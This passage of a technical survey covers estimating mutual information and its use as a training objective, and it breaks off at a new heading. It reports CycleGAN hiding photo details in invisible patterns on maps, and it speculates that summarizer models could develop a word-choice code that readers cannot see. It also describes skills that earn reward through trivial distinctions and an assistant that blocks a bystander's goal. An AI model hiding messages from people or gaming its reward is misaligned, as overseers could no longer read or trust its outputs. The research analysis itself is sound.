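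When a single pair of variables shares a lot of information, rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can distort the estimate, and more samples would not fix this. Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.999999 share 6.56 nats. The formula would give 6.21 if the correlation were measured as 0.999998, and infinity if it were rounded to 1. In general, a small error in the correlation causes an error about e^(2I) times as large in the estimate, where I is the mutual information. According to Foresti and colleagues, the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use are accurate to roughly one part in a million, and in their tests the estimates leveled off near the same 6.6 nats.

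Rare but informative events also make estimates unreliable, even when pointwise mutual information can be calculated exactly. Suppose 99% of pairs score 0.01 nats and the other 1% score 18.4. The true average is 0.19 nats, but 37% of samples of 100 pairs contain no high-scoring pair and average 0.01. Foresti and colleagues argue that some of the variance usually attributed to estimators comes from distributions like this one.

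### Assumptions about the data

The sampling theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator based on a correct assumption about the data can do better.

If the data are Gaussian, their correlations determine the mutual information. Abdelaleem and colleagues created Gaussian data with ten underlying coordinates, copied each 50 times to make 500, and recovered the right value from correlations alone. The method failed when they cubed one of the variables, although cubing is reversible and so doesn't change the mutual information. When they passed the data through a nonlinear network instead, the estimate rose without limit as they let the method use more coordinates.

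A designer who chooses the distribution of X also knows H(X). For any guess q, adding H(X) to the average of log q(x|y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and only the average has to be estimated. Suppose a designer puts a random 40-digit code into each of 100 documents, asks a model to repeat it, and gets the right code every time. The code has an entropy of 92 nats. With 99% confidence, the model's error rate is below 4.5%. If q gives probability 0.99 to the code in the answer and spreads the rest over all the others, the code and the answer therefore share at least 87 nats. If the designer did not know how the codes were drawn, the theorem would require around 10¹⁸ documents to establish this bound. The bound applies only to the code and does not show whether the model used the rest of the document.

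### Giving up the guarantee

Because of their theorem, McAllester and Stratos dropped the requirement that the estimate be a lower bound. They recommend estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies, because the error in measuring each model's loss on a sample of size N shrinks like 1/√N, even when the entropy is large.

They tested this on 128 pairs of Gaussian coordinates, with 128 samples at each training step. When the true value was 106.3 nats, the difference of entropies gave 104.2, NWJ gave 50, MINE gave 35, and InfoNCE gave 4.85, the most it can give with 128 samples. The result hardly changed when the models used logistic distributions instead of Gaussian ones. But they tuned every estimator using the true value, which is unknown in practice, and their models assumed a simple distribution close to that of the data.

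The accuracy still depends on both models being good. McAllester and Stratos point out that a lower bound on entropy would require ruling out a predictor far better than any that exists today, which nobody can do.

The diffusion estimator MMG also gives no bound, but Yu and colleagues report strong results for it. After training on 100,000 samples, its most stable version succeeded on 39 of 40 tasks in a standard synthetic benchmark, compared with 35 for MINDE. The true mutual information in those tasks is below 2 nats. MMG also passed versions of Song and Ermon's tests on handwritten digits, in which one variable was an image and the other was its top rows.

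Yu and colleagues then raised the true value to between 10 and 15 nats. The stable version underestimated it because that version measures the distance between two denoisers, and neural networks learn smoothed denoisers that are closer together than the ideal ones. A less stable version was more accurate, so a user would have to know roughly how much information to expect before choosing between them. These tests used only three coordinates per variable, and the data were either Gaussian or a reversible transformation of Gaussian data. Every method performed poorly on a spiral-shaped transformation. In one spiral example with a true value of 9.90, the better of two reported estimates was about 8.1. Heavy-tailed data are difficult even when there is little information. For one such distribution with a true value of 0.45 nats, the less stable version gave 0.77, with a standard deviation of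 more than 1 across runs.

### Compressing first and checking the result

The CIFAR-10 results suggest reducing the data to a few numbers before estimating mutual information. By the data processing inequality, compression cannot increase mutual information, so a valid lower bound for the compressed data is also valid for the originals. But the compression can discard what the variables share. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that methods that compress X and Y separately have sometimes missed the shared signal.

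Their own work explains when a small sample can be enough. They generated variables with 500 coordinates each from varying numbers of hidden coordinates, always with 4 bits of mutual information. With ten hidden coordinates, 256 samples were enough for a nearly exact estimate. With 100, the critic recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 its estimate was far too low. The number of observed coordinates stayed the same, but spreading the 4 bits over more hidden coordinates weakened the signal in each.

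Because nobody knows the number of hidden coordinates in real data, they propose a procedure for checking an estimate:

1. Train the critic on part of the data and follow the estimate on held-out data. The training estimate keeps rising as the critic memorizes its examples, while the held-out one peaks and then falls. Stop at the peak and report the training estimate from that point.
2. Repeat with critics that summarize each input in more and more numbers, until the estimate stops rising.
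3. Split the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the mutual information from each part. If the average changes along a straight line as the parts get smaller, extend the line to the value expected for unlimited data. If it curves, report that the estimate failed.

On pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only their label, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from about 16,000 samples, against a true value of 3.3. For noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, estimates from a critic and image network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 samples. When Abdelaleem and colleagues used a pretrained image network and kept it fixed, the estimate settled quickly at about 3 bits, though most of the data requirement had moved to the pretraining.

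The procedure can still fail without warning. If the critic is too weak to detect part of the dependence, the line may be straight even though the estimate is wrong. The extrapolated estimate is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The successes are all at or below about 10 bits (7 nats), well within the range that the theorem permits.

### Learning to estimate

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) generated 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information and trained a network to predict that value from the samples. Each dataset had 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. The trained network produces a new estimate in a single pass, and one version also returns an uncertainty interval.

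MIST had a mean squared error of 0.28 on families of distributions included in its training, using 300 to 500 samples, compared with 27 for KSG. On new families produced by the same software, the figures were 8.8 and 43. MIST was still clearly better, but its estimates were typically off by about 3 nats.

This accuracy is consistent with the theorem. Five hundred samples can certify at most 17 nats, but MIST's training data included values up to 40. Its estimates above 17 nats depend on the new data resembling the training data, and it cannot predict values beyond its training range. The upper limit of its interval failed 27.5% of the time on unfamiliar families, compared with 4.3% on familiar ones. Gritsai and colleagues provide a measure of how far a new dataset lies from the training data, which predicts errors fairly well. They have not shown that MIST works on discrete or highly structured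 data, such as text.

MIST also fails Song and Ermon's processing and additivity tests, though it roughly passes the independence test. MIST guided the search better than KSG or MINE in one small optimization task, finding the two informative features among 32, but Gritsai and colleagues say it may need further work before it is reliable as a general training objective.

### What this means for text

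Related texts can share a lot of mutual information. McAllester and Stratos used the difference of entropies to estimate about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and about 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. The true value for shuffled pairs is zero, so these results roughly indicate the error when the true value is low. The 120-bit estimate has no similar check. It came from an older type of language model, and a stronger model would lower both of the losses being subtracted, which could raise or lower the difference.

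If the estimate for news articles is right, certifying it without assumptions would take at least 10¹⁷ pairs of articles. Certifying the estimate for translations would take at least about 14 million pairs of sentences. InfoNCE would need far more candidates to reach either estimate, because its ceiling grows as ln K rather than 2 ln K.

Benchmarks offer little help at these levels. Researchers can pair texts by topic, as Foresti and colleagues paired images by class, so that the true mutual information is known. But a choice among ten topics provides only 2.3 nats, and an estimator that measures this correctly may still fail on the names, numbers and qualifications that make an answer depend on one particular document.

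A loose lower bound can also limit what a model learns. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) gives the example of video. The information that successive frames share grows with the number of objects in the scene, but a model can pick out the true next frame from a random selection by tracking only a few objects, so training on that task does little to make it represent the rest. The same problem should arise with text. If the wrong candidates are random documents, the general topic may be enough to match an answer to its source, and the objective then stops improving before the details matter.

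Ozair and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. This limits how much a critic can gain by exaggerating one small difference, and they report more complete representations on their image tasks. But someone must choose how to measure the distance between data points. They used Euclidean distance for images, but the choice is harder for sentences, since adding the word "not" barely changes the text yet reverses its meaning.

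Mutual information is easier to estimate when the variable of interest has few possible values. Fränken and colleagues, for instance, ask whether a response followed a principle or its opposite. If those are the only two options, the mutual information is at most 0.69 nats. We can estimate this from a modest sample, and InfoNCE can nearly reach it with a moderate number of candidates. The mutual information between a long answer and a long document has no such low upper bound. A designer can plant random facts in the document and certify that the model uses them, but the result applies only to those facts.

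## Why raising the estimate need not produce the intended behavior

Training a model to raise an estimate of mutual information can change the model in useless ways even when the estimate is exact, because mutual information does not determine what the shared information means or how easily anyone can read it. Training on a poor estimate can still improve the model.

### Better representations without more information

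By 2019, several methods learned good image representations by raising a lower bound on the mutual information between two views of the same picture. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether such representations were good because of the information in them. They cut each image into top and bottom halves, passed each half through an encoder (a network that turns an input into a representation), and trained the encoders to raise the bound between the two representations. They then checked how well a linear classifier, which can only take weighted sums, could identify the digit from the representation.

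In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that are reversible by construction, so the true mutual information could not change during training. The lower bound used to estimate it rose anyway, and a linear classifier trained on the representations became more accurate, because training had rearranged the same information into a form that was easier for the classifier to use. They also trained a reversible encoder to make classification harder. Its representations carried just as much information, but the linear classifier did worse with them than with the raw pixels.

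In one comparison, a critic made of a multilayer neural network gave a tighter bound on mutual information than a bilinear critic, but the bilinear critic led to better representations. A bilinear critic multiplies coordinates of the two representations together and takes a weighted sum of the products. A likely reason for the result is that a powerful critic can extract information even when the encoder represents it in a complicated way, whereas a simple critic gives high scores only if the encoder has already made the information easy to extract.

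The encoder's architecture also affected the quality of the representations. At the same value of the bound, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, did better than a plain network.

InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information only if the wrong candidates are independent random draws, but practitioners often use candidates that resemble the right one, such as patches of the same picture. These can improve the representation because the critic must use more detail to tell them apart, but the estimate may then exceed the mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that these methods succeed less because they maximize mutual information than because they resemble metric learning, an older technique that places matching items close together and other items far apart.

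### Representations that leave things out

Ozair and colleagues measured how much a model leaves out, using pictures that each contained one letter from each of up to nine alphabets. Each picture was paired with another containing the next letter of each alphabet. The alphabets have 41 to 55 letters, so each adds about 4 nats of mutual information, for a total of 34.4 nats with all nine. With 50,000 training pairs, an InfoNCE-type contrastive objective produced nearly perfect representations of pictures with one or two letters, but much worse representations of pictures with three.

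Ozair and colleagues attribute the drop to the limit on how much mutual information one can certify from a sample, which they give as ln N, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 pairs. The mutual information is 8.0 nats with two letters and 11.8 with three, so the drop occurs where they expected it. But McAllester and Stratos proved a limit of 2 ln N + 5 for mutual information, which is 26.6 nats here, so their theorem alone doesn't explain a failure at three letters.

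Their other explanation is that one visible difference is enough to tell the partner from the other candidates. Suppose each picture contains nine letters, each from a different alphabet, and a critic that can read only the two largest alphabets has to find the partner among 128 candidates. Those two letters have 55 × 52 = 2,860 possible combinations, so 96% of the time no wrong candidate matches the partner in both. An ideal critic limited to these two alphabets would score 4.82 nats out of a possible 4.85. Learning the other seven alphabets, which account for 26.5 nats, would add only 0.03 nats to its score.

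Ozair and colleagues propose a Wasserstein-based objective instead. With it, quality still fell as they added letters, but more gradually. The gain was small on photographs of faces cut into left and right halves, where the score for predicting facial attributes rose from 0.85 to 0.87 with plain networks and from 0.82 to 0.87 with convolutional ones.

### Information hidden from view

A model can fully satisfy an information objective in a way no person would notice. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a clear example in a system that translates between aerial photographs and street maps. They trained it on about 1,000 of each, without indicating which map matched which photograph.

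CycleGAN trains two networks together. F turns photographs into maps, and G turns maps into photographs. Separate classifiers penalize generated maps and photographs that look unrealistic. A reconstruction loss penalizes differences between a photograph x and G(F(x)), the photograph recovered from the generated map, and does the same for maps. The designers hoped this loss would make the map depict what was in the photograph.

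Reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the information that the map carries about the photograph, even though mutual information does not appear in the loss. The bound is the one described earlier, H(X) plus the average of log q(x|y), where y is the generated map and q is a distribution centered on G's reconstruction. H(X) is fixed by the data, so a smaller reconstruction error raises the bound.

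The two demands conflict because a real street map doesn't show the color of a roof or the position of each tree. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so no network could recover the right one from an ordinary map. F learned to encode the missing details in a faint pattern on the map, and G learned to decode it. In one example, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid gray.

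Chu and colleagues confirmed the explanation by altering the maps. Random noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range, changed the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels had little effect, so most of the information was in small differences between neighboring pixels and not in the visible map.

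They also edited a tree into a photograph in one place, then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees.

More accurate estimation would not have exposed the problem, because the map did contain the information. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for details it cannot show, so that training rewards F less for hiding them in the picture. Similarly, if training rewards a text summary for how well another model can reconstruct the source from it, the two models could develop a code of word choices and punctuation that means nothing to a reader.

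### Skills that differ without mattering

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does, which normally requires someone to define a task. Skill discovery replaces the task with a random code Z, which a simulated robot receives at the start of each trial. The robot earns a reward if its behavior reveals the code. The behavior for each code is called a skill.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used version, DIAYN. With S for the robot's state and A for its action, it maximizes

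I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The codes are equally likely, which fixes H(Z) at its maximum. A classifier q guesses the code from the state and stands in for the unknown probability in H(Z|S). The last term rewards random action, which should push skills apart, since a robot that moves erratically stays recognizable only if the other skills are far away. Apart from that term, the reward at each step is

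log q(z|s) − log p(z)

and its average is a lower bound on I(S;Z).

Without any task reward, DIAYN taught a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run forward and backward and to do flips. But DIAYN's own reward barely increases once the classifier can identify the skill from the state. With 50 skills, the reward is 3.91 nats (ln 50) when the classifier is certain and already 3.90 when it is 99% sure. Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse.

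Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that DIAYN, with continuous codes and no hint about which coordinates to use, taught a simulated four-legged "ant" only to strike different poses on the spot. Mutual information does not depend on the scale of a movement, so a small bend of a joint can identify a skill as well as a walk across the room can, and it is easier to learn. Earlier researchers had often avoided this problem by giving the classifier only the robot's position on the floor. That produces walking, but it amounts to choosing the behavior by hand.

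The repair by Park, Choi and colleagues, called LSD, starts from a mutual information bound. Let φ be a network that represents the robot's state, and let Δ = φ(final state) − φ(first state). If q is a bell curve of variance 1 centered on Δ, then apart from a constant

log q = −½‖z − Δ‖² = z·Δ − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the robot's behavior. The expression is highest when Δ equals z, which φ can achieve by magnifying a tiny movement. LSD keeps only z·Δ and requires that φ never place two states farther apart than they are. For a code of length 1, the reward then cannot exceed the distance between the first and last states, so the robot has to travel farther to earn more. LSD covered more ground than earlier methods in five simulated environments.

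Distance between states is a poor guide when the robot sees only camera images, because pixel differences say little about movement. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. They replace mutual information with the Wasserstein version that Ozair and colleagues proposed, and after simplification the reward for a step from s to s′ is again

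(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

with the constraint that states one step apart stay within distance 1 in φ. METRA was the first method of its kind to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images alone.

Both repairs add a judgment about which differences count, which mutual information does not provide. Favoring travel is a sensible default for a walking robot, but skills that move it far can still be useless or dangerous. Later work uses more outside guidance. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains its representation on examples of real motions, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) adds people's judgments to a mutual information objective.

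Penalizing mutual information has a similar limitation. The DUSDi method is designed to give each skill a single effect by raising the information between a skill and its target while lowering the information between the skill and everything else. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) shows that this can fail because the penalty does not directly reduce side effects. If every skill knocks over the same vase, the vase's state contains no information about which skill the robot used, so the penalty is zero.

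*UpSkill* (2026) applies skill learning to language models. It aims to make a model's repeated answers to one problem follow different approaches, which should raise the chance that at least one of them is correct. Diversity is closer to the actual goal here than it is for a robot. But *SCALAR* (2026) notes that classifier-based objectives can stop improving once the classifier separates the skills perfectly. A language model could reach that point by varying only its phrasing.

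### Empowering a user

Empowerment uses mutual information to measure an agent's influence over the future. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next few actions and the resulting state. Someone who can walk into any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and locking two of the doors reduces it to 1 bit. An assistant that maximizes a user's empowerment doesn't need to know what the user wants.

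Researchers usually calculate the mutual information from the person's actual behavior instead of searching for its largest possible value, and they call the result effective empowerment. Someone who always goes to the kitchen has no effective empowerment, even if every door is open.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found that estimated empowerment correlates strongly with how well language models perform in text games and on websites. This supports using the estimate as a measurement, but the agents had not been trained to raise it, and the correlation may not hold for agents that have.

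Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did train on a substitute for it, to build a programming assistant that knows when to stop. They start from an upper bound:

I(next word; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next word | text so far)

One method for training a coding assistant estimates entropy from the probability a language model assigns to what the programmer wrote. For each training example, it finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest only that. The assistant then fills in the predictable code and leaves the next decision to the programmer.

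The upper bound justifies letting the assistant write words that are almost certain, because writing them gives the programmer almost no influence. It doesn't show that unpredictable words are influential. For example, the wording of a comment is hard to guess but barely affects the code that follows. The method never estimates how the programmer's choice changes the future, which is what empowerment means.

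The method still worked well in simulation. A language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems, and with one of the assistants, the rate of correct programs was more than double that of the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to stop after a fixed or random number of words, so the choice of stopping point mattered. The simulated programmer was the model that had written the training examples, but the method also had the highest success rate when a different model played the programmer.

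Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try two assistants without knowing which was which. One was trained for empowerment, and the other was an untrained model with a cap on length. Fourteen people preferred the trained assistant, and participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other. The two did not differ significantly in how relevant people found them. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long, so participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. A suggestion also needed a probability of only about 6%, compared with 80% in the simulation.

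An assistant can also empower its user in ways that disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in small simulated grids with movable boxes. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant and under one that acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often the trained assistant reduced it across 100 random layouts.

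| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximize the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm was incidental. In one layout, an assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the trial.

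The empowerment objective did less damage than goal inference when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because their empowerment estimate assumed a bystander who moves at random, so the assistant already allowed for those movements and gained little by freezing the bystander. If so, the better result came from that modeling assumption and not from mutual information itself.

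They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original objective had reduced the bystander's influence, the joint objective raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person's influence.

### A poor measurement as a training signal

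The defence of these objectives is that a training signal only has to improve the model. A bound can do this even if it is far below the true mutual information, or rises while the information stays constant. The reversible encoders of Tschannen and colleagues, for example, became more useful as the bound rose.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, make the most detailed case for this view. They argue that METRA's success does not require the Wasserstein distance. In theory METRA limits every single step in φ, but in practice it limits only the average. After long training, the average squared step was 0.99, close to the limit of 1, while individual steps varied widely. With only the average limited, METRA's objective for φ is approximately a contrastive lower bound on mutual information:

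average of f(s,s′,z) − average of log [average over random codes z′ of e^f(s,s′,z′)]

where f = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. When Zheng and colleagues trained φ on this bound instead, the ant explored as much ground as before. Their simplified method, CSF, performed about as well as METRA across six simulated robot tasks.

Other tests of CSF weaken the case for mutual information itself. CSF trains φ on the whole bound but rewards the robot only with the first term. When the reward also included the second term, so that the robot maximized the bound itself, the robot failed to discover skills. That term penalizes large steps in φ, much like the ½‖Δ‖² that LSD drops. Changing the form of the critic was also "catastrophic for performance", although other critics give valid lower bounds on the same mutual information.

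To show that a particular loss works, researchers should increase the amount of training on it and check that the behavior keeps improving on a test that does not use the critic. They should also compare it with a simple alternative that matches it in side effects, such as the length and number of suggestions in the programming study. CSF does well on independent testing, because the researchers counted the places the robot visited and the goals it reached. They do not know whether it would work in environments with many objects or where the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

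The benefit could be attributed to mutual information only if it persisted with another valid bound or critic and grew as the bound got tighter. The digit experiments and CSF both provide evidence against this. A designer who reuses one of these objectives should therefore keep its critic, architecture and choice of pairs, and retest the behavior after changing any of them.

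## The dispute over the information bottleneck in deep learning

Between 2015 and 2017, Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed that deep networks generalize, or do well on examples outside their training data, because they learn to discard information about their inputs, a process called compression. Other researchers then found networks that generalized without visible compression, and traced much of the reported compression to how it was measured. The dispute matters for steering because it tested whether a falling estimate of mutual information shows that a network has discarded information it doesn't need.

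### The theory

A deep network processes its input X in layers, and each layer's output T is a list of numbers computed from the previous layer. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the bottleneck objective, I(T;X) − β I(T;Y), to every layer, with the correct label as Y. The data processing inequality implies that no layer can recover information about the label that an earlier layer lost. An ideal network would therefore keep all the information about Y while each layer discarded more of the other information in X. They proposed plotting each layer on an "information plane", with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical.

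Tishby and Zaslavsky use a finite-sample bound to argue that compression is "necessary for generalization". If a layer can take K different values, an estimate of its information about the label from n training examples may be wrong by an amount proportional to K/√n. They replace K with the effective number of values, 2^I(X;T), where I(X;T) is the number of bits the layer holds about the input. A layer with 10 bits has about 1,024 effective values and one with 5 bits has 32, so the possible error is 32 times smaller for the second layer. Getting the same improvement from more data would take 1,024 times as many examples.

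The bound does not support that conclusion, because it can guarantee a small error when information is low but cannot show that the error is large when information is high. The argument also treats the mapping from X to T as fixed in advance, although training chooses the mapping using the same examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) cites a counterexample in which the network memorizes its training labels. For instance, a lookup table could return the stored yes-or-no label for every training input and "yes" for everything else. Its output holds at most one bit about the input and fits the training data perfectly, but it is useless for new inputs.

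### The 2017 experiment

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the theory on a small network. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, each with a yes-or-no label. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and the neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To compute the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins, replaced each neuron's output with its bin, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and label.

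Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In the fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In the compression phase, they lost information about the input while keeping most of what they had about the label. The researchers attributed the network's ability to generalize to the compression phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. Early in training, different batches change the weights in similar ways. Once the training error is small, the updates are mostly noise, and the weights move randomly among settings that fit the data about equally well. The two researchers argued that this random movement erases any detail of the input that is not needed to predict the label. But in their own results, compression also removed information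 about the label when they trained on only 5% of the patterns.

The sampling problems of high-dimensional estimation did not arise here, because the experiment covered every possible input. Critics objected to the bins.

### What the bins measure

The network is deterministic, so a given input always produces the same output and the same bins. The conditional entropy of the bins given the input is therefore zero, and

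I(X;Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T))

The plotted "information about the input" measures only how widely the outputs spread across the bins. Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that this differs from I(X;T), and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the correction in a footnote.

Without bins, the mutual information is usually infinite. Suppose X is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and T is a copy of it. Rounding T down to one decimal place leaves ten equally likely values, which give 3.3 bits of information about X. Each further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits. By the data processing inequality, T has at least as much information about X as any rounded version of T, so I(X;T) is infinite.

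When the input takes a limited number of values, as in the 2017 experiment, the information is finite but typically constant. The tanh function never maps two different numbers to the same output, so for almost any choice of weights, the 4,096 input patterns produce 4,096 different outputs in the last layer. I(X;T) is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training, apart from the effects of numerical rounding.

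A single neuron shows how the choice of bins can create phases. Its input is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and its output is tanh(w × input), where training increases the weight w from 0.01 to 2. The table gives the estimated information in bits for different numbers of bins.

| Weight | Outputs | True value | 2 bins | 30 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.01, ±0.03 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
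| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.99999 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With 30 bins, the estimate rises and then falls, as in the two reported phases. With 2 bins, it never changes, and with 100 bins, it falls only after the weight passes 2.3. The neuron distinguishes all four inputs throughout.

Another common activation function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With the same four inputs, it gives outputs of 0, 0, w and 3w, which hold 1.5 bits at any positive weight. Suppose 100 bins cover the range from zero to 6, the largest output reached during training. At the start of training, the weight is so small that all four outputs fall in the lowest bin, and the estimate is 0 bits. As the weight grows, the estimate rises to 1.5 bits and stays there. The binning creates this apparent growth, just as it creates the apparent compression with tanh.

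Some researchers assume a small amount of noise in T instead of using bins. This also gives a finite answer, but one that depends on the scale of the outputs. Suppose one layer multiplies a Gaussian input of variance 1 by c and the next layer divides by c. The final output is the same for every c. If the calculation assumes noise of variance 1 between the two layers, the calculated information is ½ log₂(1 + c²), which is 0.5 bits for c = 1 and 3.3 bits for c = 10. The calculation therefore loses a basic property of true mutual information, which does not change when a layer is rescaled.

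### Networks that do not compress

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested each of the theory's claims. They reproduced the original result with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training, with no compression phase. The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, where they assumed Gaussian noise instead of using bins to estimate mutual information. It also appeared with a version of the neighbor-counting estimator KSG.

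"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" attributes the difference between tanh and ReLU networks to the shape of their activation functions. As training increases the weights of a tanh network, more outputs approach −1 or 1 and fall into the same outer bins. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, so its positive outputs can keep spreading. The 2018 version of the paper mainly emphasized this difference in shape. The abstract of the 2019 version adds that the original findings reflect the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information. A more accurate estimator would not solve this, because the result depends on which bins or noise the researcher assumes.

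Saxe and colleagues tested whether generalization depends on compression, using linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums. With Gaussian inputs and an assumed noise level, the mutual information in these networks can be calculated exactly. One network generalized well and another overfitted badly, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones, but neither compressed. They also trained tanh networks on 30% of the 12-digit patterns, and these compressed but still overfitted modestly. Compression as measured here was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

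Compression also didn't require randomness in training. When Saxe and colleagues used the entire training set for every update, which removes the random choice of batch, the tanh networks compressed much as before. They also found the change from consistent to noisy updates in networks that never compressed. The original explanation had a logical gap too. Random updates make the final weights vary between training runs, but this doesn't mean that the weights from a single run leave more uncertainty about the input.

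Their last experiment is the most relevant to removing a feature. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input, I(X;T), showed no compression. The network learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs while it learned to use the others. So a network can discard irrelevant information without any fall in I(X;T), and a fall in I(X;T) doesn't show which information was lost.

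These results rule out the theory as a general account of deep learning, but they don't show that ReLU networks never compress in any useful sense. Saxe and colleagues also had to choose bins or noise for their measurements, and the ReLU example above shows that such choices can produce growth as easily as compression.

### Compression as clustering

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the network itself during both training and use, so that I(X;T) was finite and later layers actually lost fine detail. Some of these networks compressed, which they traced to clustering, in which the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together until the noise blurred them into one another.

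Clustering also explains the binned results, because H(Bin(T)) falls when outputs gather in fewer bins. But in a deterministic network, the clustered points remain distinct, and a later layer can separate them by magnifying small differences. The measured compression is therefore a change in how the outputs are arranged, with no loss of information.

That change may still be useful, because a classifier can separate tight, well-spaced groups more easily than scattered points. The reversible encoders described earlier similarly became more useful while their information stayed the same. A designer who wants such groups could measure distances between examples directly. But clustering does not guarantee that information is removed, and removal is necessary if the network must be unable to recover, for example, a person's gender.

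### When the label leaves nothing to trade

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2019), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, found a problem that would remain even with perfect measurement. In most classification datasets, each input has exactly one correct label. A representation then can't hold more information about the label than about the input, but it can hold equal amounts, up to the label's entropy H(Y). All the best trade-offs therefore lie on a straight line where I(T;X) = I(T;Y). If r is this shared amount, the bottleneck objective becomes

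r − βr = (1 − β) r

For β below 1, the minimum is at r = 0, where T holds no information. For β above 1, it is at r = H(Y), where T holds the whole label. At exactly 1, every value of r gives the same objective value. The solution therefore jumps from one extreme to the other as β passes 1, contrary to the theory's assumption that it would move gradually from more compression to less. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest squaring the first term, which gives r² − βr. This is smallest at r = β/2, so different values of β select different points.

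Squaring restores control over how much information T holds, but not over which information. With ten equally common digits, H(Y) is 3.3 bits. A representation that encodes only whether the digit is odd or even holds 1 bit about the label and 1 bit about the picture, so it lies on the line. Another representation could give the exact digit a random 30% of the time and a blank otherwise. It also holds 1 bit about each, so it is just as good by this measure, even though leaving blanks at random is not a useful abstraction.

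This also undermines the idea that successive layers lose a little information about the label in exchange for more compression. In a classifier with almost no errors, every layer must keep nearly all the information about the label, because later layers can't recover what an earlier one loses. The layers may still differ in how much other information they keep.

### Replies from defenders

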